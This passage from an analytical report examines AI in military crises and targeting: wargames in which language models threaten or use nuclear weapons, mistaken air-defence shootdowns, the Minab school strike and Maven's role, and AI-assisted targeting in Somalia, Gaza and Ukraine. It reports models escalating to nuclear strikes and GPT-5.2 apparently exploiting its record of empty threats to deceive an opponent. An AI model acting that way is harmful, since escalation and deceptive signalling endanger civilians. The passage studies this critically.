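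GPT-5.2's opponents also failed to predict the change. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but took only conventional action. On turn 19, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not fully carrying out its threats and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation. Either way, Gemini based its prediction on an accurate record of past behaviour, which was no longer a reliable guide once the deadline was close.

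But the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models were told that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" because defeat would destroy the nation. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in global power, and gave no such encouragement. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike story without an enforced deadline, which is a closer comparison, but he does not say how many rounds there were. Running every story both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

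The scoring also encouraged escalation. GPT-5.2 lost every match against another model in the games without a deadline because it showed restraint, so its later aggression was partly better play. Payne's results show that these models will use or threaten nuclear weapons under rules that reward it. They are much weaker evidence about what the models would advise a government that cares about survivors, allies and the years after the war.

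*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which language models played two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the states avoided war over several turns, although they did stage nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson had expected escalation because of Rivera's and Payne's results, so they raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The first version shows that escalation is not inevitable when language models play, and that the scenario matters a great deal.

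### The same crisis, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI used single questions to test how stable such choices are. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios that could escalate to nuclear war and asked eight models to recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order.

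Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, but his are per game and those of Jensen and colleagues are per answer. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The remaining difference could come from the scoring, the stories or how hostility builds up over a long game.

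All five of a model's answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would miss this disagreement. Asking several times is quick and would reveal it, but consistent advice can still be unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

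Wording had a smaller effect than in Payne's games. Some versions of each question included sentences stating that the state's survival was at risk and that a large nuclear strike was a possible response. Adding these sentences raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but made no statistically significant difference for the other five models.

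The country receiving the advice mattered more. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because nuclear states have different policies and some threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

Limiting the models to fixed options may also have kept them from giving more cautious or complicated advice. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the crises, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics tested, models that chose it mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by recommending diplomacy backed by pressure.

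### Whether the models are only playing a part

A language model may treat an invented crisis as a story and write what a dramatic leader would do. Some of Payne's transcripts support this. His instructions described one leader's style as "Intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated the phrase when it explained its moves. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", but part of that personality came from his instructions.

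Payne replies that all three models played both leaders and each kept its distinctive style, which a script alone would not explain. The models also seemed to weigh the evidence they received. In the first-strike story, which pressured the players to attack before it was too late, Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions.

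The questions from Jensen and colleagues used real countries, and the models often reasoned from real policies. In a sample of answers advising China, a quarter mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. This makes it less likely that those answers were simply fiction, but it does not show that a model would give the same advice in a real crisis. Good behaviour in a game doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a crisis either. Officers also can't assume that a model would recognise a real crisis and become more careful, because the crisis, like the game, would reach it largely as text.

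### Whether people would do better

People escalate too, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison. It would be unfair to compare models in a game with leaders in real crises, who have had their own lives at risk and have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Payne adds that this record may be partly due to luck, and that the taboo against nuclear weapons might break under enough pressure.

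Lamparth's experiment is better evidence because people and models faced the same crisis, and the models could be more aggressive than the people. But it used older models and offered no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues left out a human baseline because experts disagree so much that a fair one would need answers from a wide range of people. They recommend collecting such answers and studying whether the models' tendencies change what people decide.

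That second study would be closer to how armed forces use these systems. In Payne's games, nobody could reject a model's move before it took effect. A commander can reject a model's advice, but might come to see a nuclear threat as an ordinary option after the model has listed it several times. To test for this effect, researchers could give the same crisis to officers working alone, models working alone, and officers advised by a model, and measure how often the advice moves officers towards escalation and how often they resist it.

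## Investigations of mistaken attacks

After a mistaken attack, investigators can establish what the screens showed, what the operators knew and how long they had to decide. Two of the best-documented cases involve automated air-defence systems that did not use modern AI. Their software sorted radar tracks by rules that engineers had written, rather than learning from data. The cases still matter for AI because the crews had much the same task as someone who supervises an AI system, which was to decide quickly, with little other evidence, whether to believe a machine's output.

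### Patriot batteries and allied aircraft, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that uses radar and missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In automatic mode, its crew is on the loop. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, though nobody was hurt.

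On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, probably because its identification equipment had failed. They thought a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

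Better information existed elsewhere, but the crew saw little of the wider air picture. Their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a neighbouring battery for contact with headquarters. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad and that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and neglected false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course if the crew had held their fire.

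A Patriot unit shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, near Karbala on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who studies autonomous weapons, describes the event in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed a ballistic missile where there was none. A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare for firing. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

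In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It counted nine engagements that destroyed enemy missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. Software that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

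The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, not to the war in Iraq, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It asked for more control by operators, better identification of friendly aircraft and better sharing of the air picture.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier work, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, described how tests had revealed misclassified tracks long before the war. The Army neither fully corrected the problem in later software nor taught crews about it. Training relied on set drills, which prepared crews to follow the system and gave them little practice in questioning it. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew has the authority to stop it.

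That conclusion does not justify always waiting, because a crew that held its fire could have died if the track over Kuwait had been a real missile.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet came from the aircraft carrier that the cruiser was there to protect. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Gettysburg also fired a missile at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed.

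The ship's Aegis system tracked the aircraft, but the captain decided to fire, so there was a human in the loop. The ships had been defending themselves against Houthi drones and missiles that night, and the captain mistook the returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. A cruise missile flying at 500 knots covers ten nautical miles in 72 seconds, so a crew that believes one is that close has very little time to investigate.

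The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found that the decision was wrong given all the information available to the captain. Problems with the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and sharing tracks had left the captain with poor situation awareness, and the team in the ship's combat centre did not help restore it. The investigators also blamed a lack of training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up repeatedly until someone responds.

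The short deadline therefore explains only part of the error. A carrier's crew knows when its jets are due back, and the crew of a cruiser that has practised with the carrier should know too. The cruiser's crew needed to know this before the jets appeared as a possible threat, because they could not learn it in 72 seconds.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged seven to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. American forces were attacking the Revolutionary Guard naval base beside the school at the same time.

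Counts of the dead differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), which carries NPR reporting, reports at least 165 civilian deaths. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some of the names on victim lists to body bags and caskets.

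CNN cites Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died, 182 people in total. However, a UN communication in July gave the total as "at least 168" dead, so the figure of 168 children may be a total mistaken for a count of children. Bloomberg gives the highest figure, nearly 200 people, including 120 children.

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In March, Reuters (2026), The New York Times (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the American military had probably attacked the school because of outdated or mistaken intelligence. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported the same for CNN in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, adding that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had used the old information to work out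 the target coordinates. Several of the sources were describing the same preliminary investigation, so these reports are not fully independent.

### How the school stayed in the database

The school building had once been part of the naval base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which summarizes CNN's reporting, describes satellite images from 2013 that show a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school. The military's target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026.

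In June 2026 Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that an intelligence analyst had recorded the change in 2019. The analyst noted it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026) is a Russian translation of the Bloomberg report.

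The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* is based on the Los Angeles Times version of the same story. Two dozen senators also described the note in a letter of 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), but they cited press reports and added "if accurate", so neither account is independent confirmation.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends on people typing in updates. At least two of the tools analysts use to record what they see in images have never been linked to it. The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with a more automated system, MARS, but the change is years late. A former senior official told Manson that in the mid-2010s some target data for low-priority areas such as Syria were 10 to 20 years out of date.

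The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images of the Minab site. If so, even those images should have shown the fence and the separate entrance, which were there by 2016. A newer image might have made the school more obvious, but someone would still have had to compare it with an earlier one and ask why the navy had put up a fence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the related point, in defence of the reviewers, that without such a comparison, people who had been told this was a military site had little reason to doubt it.

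The tests that developers usually run on image-detection software don't check for this kind of error. A detector could have outlined every building in Minab correctly while the wrong label stayed in the database. No one has reported that Iran disguised the school or tried to deceive the Americans about it.

### Warnings and missing checks

The commanders did have a more general warning. On 7 July CNN reported that senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date and needed rechecking. Common Dreams attributes this to three of CNN's sources. The alerts appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets.

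Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Cohen reported for CNN on 16 July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The same sources said this directly contributed to the attack on the school.

The alerts were about the age of the data, and there is no report that any mentioned a school. An officer who saw the same warning on hundreds of targets could not have told which one was dangerous without checking them.

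How much time the staff had is disputed. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. But updating several thousand old targets in North Korea from 2017 took American intelligence agencies more than a year. If "several thousand" means 4,000, they updated fewer than 80 a week. At that pace, the 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours in Iran would have taken about three months to update.

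But the North Korean work included collecting new images and other intelligence. A search for obvious schools and hospitals is much quicker. If looking up one target on a public map and comparing two existing satellite images took ten minutes, 20 analysts could screen 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. Such a search could miss a hidden clinic, but the Minab school had a separate entrance, and a fair amount of information about it was public. Unlike the crews of the Patriot battery and the Gettysburg, the planners were also working to a starting date their own side had chosen.

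American targeting doctrine offers a further, optional check called target vetting, in which staff confirm that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this check on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder could not establish whether anyone had requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that as early as 2017 it was hard to find people for these jobs.

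The Pentagon had also cut the staff who specialised in protecting civilians. A programme that began in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack and to study the risks in depth. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, published by ProPublica, that the administration ended the programme in 2025. Bloomberg later reported, according to EconoTimes, that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. A larger team might not have reached this site among a thousand others, although its purpose is to find places like a school next to a naval base.

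### Maven's disputed role

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to the kind of human mistake common in war. Bloomberg's later investigation attributed a larger role to Maven. People involved in the internal review said that Maven took in the wrong label and included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much, and that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

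Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Bloomberg likewise described a system that informed human decisions. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and no published account claims otherwise. These statements do not show how carefully anyone checked the entry.

Reports also differ about the role of Anthropic's Claude, which was then part of Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that it helps officers identify points of interest and "does not directly create targets". Neither account shows that Claude examined the Minab entry.

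Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. It would therefore have been involved in a mistaken strike whether or not it made mistakes more likely, so its use alone does not show that it was partly to blame.

### People and stale data, or pace

The case for blaming people and stale data is that the entry was wrong by 2016 and the analyst's note went astray in 2019, years before this war, and that commanders chose to go ahead after the platform warned that the intelligence was old.

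Something similar had happened without modern AI. Before the Belgrade bombing, the databases staff used to check targets did not contain the Chinese embassy's current location. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but those doubts did not stop the attack.

Those who blame the pace of AI-assisted targeting can accept all of this, because a wrong database entry harms nobody until someone acts on it. They argue that Maven let a headquarters assemble more targets than its staff could verify, and that staff trusted the result because the system seemed to have combined every source. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces use such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

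The speed may not have come from the software, though. Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, described the opening attack as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Planners in 2003 prepared an attack about half as large without Maven, although with a far bigger targeting staff. Political leaders also decided when the war would begin, and officials cut the civilian-harm teams. Either decision could have removed checks even in a headquarters without AI.

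The two explanations fit together under the earlier rule that a team's wrong approvals equal the number of false alerts multiplied by the share that people accept. Stale data put a false target on the list. Haste, misplaced trust and missing staff may each have made people more likely to accept it. The remaining dispute is whether the same commanders, with the same database but a slower way of building the list, would have caught the error.

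Several kinds of evidence could help to decide this:

- **The history of the target list.** If planners had already scheduled the site for the first day before Maven recommended it, the recommendation probably made little difference.
- **The system's logs.** These could show how long reviewers spent on the Minab entry, whether they opened the images and who dismissed the warning.
- **Earlier campaigns.** If commanders dismissed warnings about old intelligence just as often before they had Maven, AI-driven pace is a poor explanation. If they usually stopped to check, it becomes a much better one.
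- **A controlled test.** Researchers could put the Minab file among ordinary target files and give them to officers, with and without a recommendation from Maven and with more or less time. The share who noticed the school in each group would measure the effects of advice and haste separately.

The failure to maintain the database is well supported by public evidence. The reports of bypassed warnings come from several sources speaking to one news organisation. The claim that Maven's speed or authority was decisive is the least certain of the three, but it is plausible, particularly because people involved in the review reported excessive confidence in Maven.

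### An unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's inquiry could answer much of this. Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead it, and the general submitted a report in April. On 19 May, Cooper said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report was still unpublished when EconoTimes covered it on 23 October 2026.

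AP (2026), which made its own reconstruction of the strike, reported that the military had evidence about it almost immediately. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. Commanders did not order the third stage, in which analysts usually review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the attacks continued.

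A US official gave a different explanation, telling CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that legal finding does not settle what part the software played.

### What Central Command changed

By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has strengthened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned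 targets before anyone authorises a strike.

Several of these changes fit the known failures well. A search of public sources could have found the school, and a system that compares records might have flagged that one described a naval facility where another described classrooms. A language model that reads old notes could be good at finding such conflicts, if it has access to the tool that stores the notes.

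Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. Unless a person updates the entry, the wrong label stays there for the next planner or program to use. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to say that everyone involved should exchange standardised intelligence and stop relying on local databases, but it acknowledged in the same document that nobody had yet settled on a single way to do this.

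More warnings might not have saved the school either, since commanders reportedly dismissed the ones they had. The stronger review procedures matter more, if they block a strike until someone has resolved the warning. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues for a firmer rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. The pause would come too late for the first victims, but it could stop the same fault from killing others. No published figures show how many wrong targets the new version of Maven has caught, or how many valid ones it has flagged by mistake.

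### Hindsight and the missing denominator

Investigators who know how an attack ended can nearly always find a clue that someone missed, because they know which of a thousand entries to look at. Suppose that 400 first-day targets carried a warning about old intelligence and that four of them were no longer military sites. An officer who dismissed any one of those warnings would have had a 99 per cent chance of being right about that target, but dismissing all 400 would have meant approving four attacks on the wrong places. Dismissing every warning looks reckless as a policy even though each dismissal looks reasonable, and an inquiry into one strike tends to examine the individual dismissal.

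The people who talk to reporters may also have reasons to favour one explanation. Intelligence officials may prefer to blame commanders who ignored warnings, while supporters of Maven may prefer to blame an old database. Their accounts can still be true, but several anonymous sources on the same side are weaker evidence than a log of what each user did.

Disasters also attract investigations that successes do not. No inquiry examined each friendly aircraft that Patriot crews correctly left alone in 2003, and no public record lists the schools that staff or software removed from target lists before the war with Iran. Without records of those cases, nobody can calculate how often the teams were wrong, or whether AI made them better or worse than earlier teams.

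An audit of ordinary strikes would help. Inspectors could pick 300 of the 1,000 first-day targets at random and check what had stood at each one. Even if they found no further mistakes, up to about eight of the other 700 targets could still be wrong, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A sample of about 450 with no mistakes would rule out five or more wrong targets among the 1,000, but inspectors would have to check nearly all of them to rule out even one.

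## Records of AI-assisted targeting across whole wars

The records of a whole campaign, unlike an inquiry into one disaster, also cover the strikes that seem to have gone well. To judge from these records whether AI made targeting better or worse, an analyst would need to know which strikes used AI, what kinds of target they hit and how many went wrong.

The kind of target matters because a headquarters may use AI mainly for its hardest work. In this invented example, it uses AI mostly for urgent targets:

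| | Urgent targets | Planned targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes with AI | 54 of 900 (6%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) |
| Wrong strikes without AI | 8 of 100 (8%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |

AI lowers the error rate for urgent and planned targets alike, yet the strikes that used it went wrong twice as often overall.

A fair comparison also needs many strikes. An analyst would need about 2,300 strikes with AI and 2,300 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent. A lower error rate does not necessarily mean less harm. If AI halves the civilian deaths per strike but commanders order three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half.

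No armed force has published records that would allow this comparison. Only partial records exist, from Somalia, Iran, Gaza and Ukraine.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven's image-detection software reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces in Somalia, in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The analysis is a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in wars. These are its main figures, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), with deaths per strike worked out from them:

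| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike.

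The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The share went from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 32 of 153 (a little over one in five). If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four.

The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Until then, American forces could generally target suspected members of the militant group al-Shabab only if they threatened the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive let them kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies. The Intercept adds that the administration loosened a requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, let lower-ranking commanders approve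 strikes and made more use of private contractors.

The directive came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. Counting March to December 2017 separately would show whether harm per strike had already risen before Maven, which could not have caused that part of the rise.

It is also unclear how many of the later strikes used AI. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the first algorithms in Somalia flickered on and off as they judged each frame of video separately. They also picked up everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The project later sent a specialist who persuaded the analysts to try again, and the software eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Manson described the technology as "extremely shonky for years after that".

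The casualty data are also less reliable because the people doing the counting changed halfway through the "after" period. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. Official figures are no substitute for these data. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted killing two civilians, far fewer than Airwars had counted.

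Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. But the figures are also poor evidence that Maven made individual strikes more dangerous. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role as long as the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it.

One case from Syria suggests how detection software could lead to additional strikes. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. An accuracy test would score the detection as a success because there was a vehicle, regardless of who was inside.

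### Maven in the Iran campaign

American officials have been open about the number of targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists the main types the White House gave: over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, which together make up well under half the total. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said publicly that Maven helped to strike all 13,000 (Harper). In a sworn declaration cited by Task & Purpose, he said the military used AI to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours.

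Officials have also described how much time the software saves. Admiral Cooper said that AI tools had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds and that people would always make the final decision, according to DefenseScoop. Croxton reported Stanley as saying that satellite images commanders once waited hours for now arrive in minutes with possible targets already marked. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, cites a general who credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. The faster warnings are easy to welcome because they can save an aircraft, and a false one usually only makes the crew take a detour.

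None of these statements gives the time a person spent checking each target, and the Pentagon has not published how many staff were involved. The well-known figure of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 comes from exercises before this war.

The closest thing to a staffing figure for the Iran war comes from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the system. In remarks broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, that is a more than thousandfold gain in productivity. If that person worked 12 hours every day, they had about five minutes per target. The claim may cover only one stage of the planning, with other people checking the results. If it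 also covers the checking, five minutes is very little time for a site that nobody has looked at for years.

Anonymous sources supply most of what the public knows about how staff used Maven. More than a dozen spoke to The Washington Post for an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. They said that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Planners added hundreds of sites in the weeks before the war, and older ones may not have been rechecked. The military was bringing in more analysts to vet targets as conditions changed. A former senior defence official warned against blaming Maven too quickly, because the United States had been building target lists for a war with Iran for decades.

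TechYes' *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* reports that an official told Manson the technology had raised American capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to as many as 5,000. CSIS similarly calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The baseline looks low, because the United States opened the 1991 Gulf War with strikes on 150 targets and, by Cooper's own comparison, the opening of the 2003 war was about half the scale of the one in Iran. Both earlier campaigns had far larger planning staffs, so the technology may well have saved labour even if the tenfold rise in capacity is overstated.

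CSIS also writes that, "by all accounts", Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Public evidence supports this well for speed and range of features, but there is almost none for accuracy. In tests that Manson reported in 2024, analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. The models have changed a great deal since then, but nobody has published a newer comparison, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss the system's wartime performance with Al-Monitor (2026). In April, the White House maintained that all 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones, weeks after officials had told reporters that American forces had probably hit the school in Minab.

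### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used at least two systems that recommend targets in Gaza. The Gospel mainly recommends buildings and other sites, while Lavender lists people with apparent links to Hamas. Much of the public evidence about both comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazine +972.

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) summarises the magazine's account that the Israeli air force ran out of worthwhile targets in earlier campaigns, when it struck 100 to 200 a day, but could keep finding more with the Gospel. Israel announced that it had struck 11,000 targets in the first 23 days of the war that began in October 2023, an average of about 478 a day. An operator reportedly gave each recommendation only a quick look.

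Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 people, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). One intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to +972, officers used those seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check alone would pass nearly every man listed by mistake. The magazine also reported that the army approved the system for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that about 10 per cent were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

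The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts contradict each other about what the system does, but they may conflict less about human review, since a tired officer could complete the required independent examination in 20 seconds. Neither side has produced logs showing how long reviewers took.

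If the reports are right, keeping the review short looks like a choice. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At five minutes each, it takes about 3,100 hours, which 20 analysts could finish in four ordinary working weeks. The extra time would help only if the analysts had other evidence to consult, and it would help less if commanders wanted the whole list within days.

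The number of civilian deaths is not enough to determine how accurate the systems were. Airwars documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month. But +972 reported that commanders had raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept in attacking a junior militant, which the military denied. Such a change would increase deaths even if every name on the list were correct.

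### Ukraine: snow, jamming and drones that finish alone

The opponent's countermeasures are easier to see in Ukraine. Both sides use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). When American staff in Germany began using Maven to find Russian forces in 2022, its algorithms had been trained mostly on desert images and could not recognise tanks in snow. The staff collected new satellite images and quickly had the models retrained, Manson said in the TechYes interview. Dense foliage and decoys have also caused problems, according to Airwars.

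The Americans passed what they found to Ukraine as "points of interest", 267 of them on the busiest day that Manson could document. They used the term partly out of legal caution, because they did not want to appear to be choosing targets. It also left Ukrainian staff to decide whether to attack. In one case, the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the American tip, which is fast for two armies sharing information, although a launcher can drive away in less time.

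Jamming is the main problem for small attack drones. A pilot usually steers by video sent over a radio link, and jammers tend to break that link near the target, when the pilot needs it most. Both armies now control some drones through a spool of optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. They have also added software that steers the drone on its final approach. After the pilot finds a target on the screen and locks on, the drone follows the image in its own camera.

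Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are broad estimates, not the results of a controlled test. They also measure only whether the drone reached what the pilot had marked, not whether the pilot had marked the right thing.

A fibre-optic link and guidance software both let a drone reach its target despite jamming, but the fibre gives the pilot much more control. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away if a civilian car appears. With guidance software, the pilot cannot check the target or call off the drone once the link is jammed. If the link fails a kilometre from the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes another 36 seconds to hit it. Both arrangements count as having a human in the loop, because a person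 picked the target.

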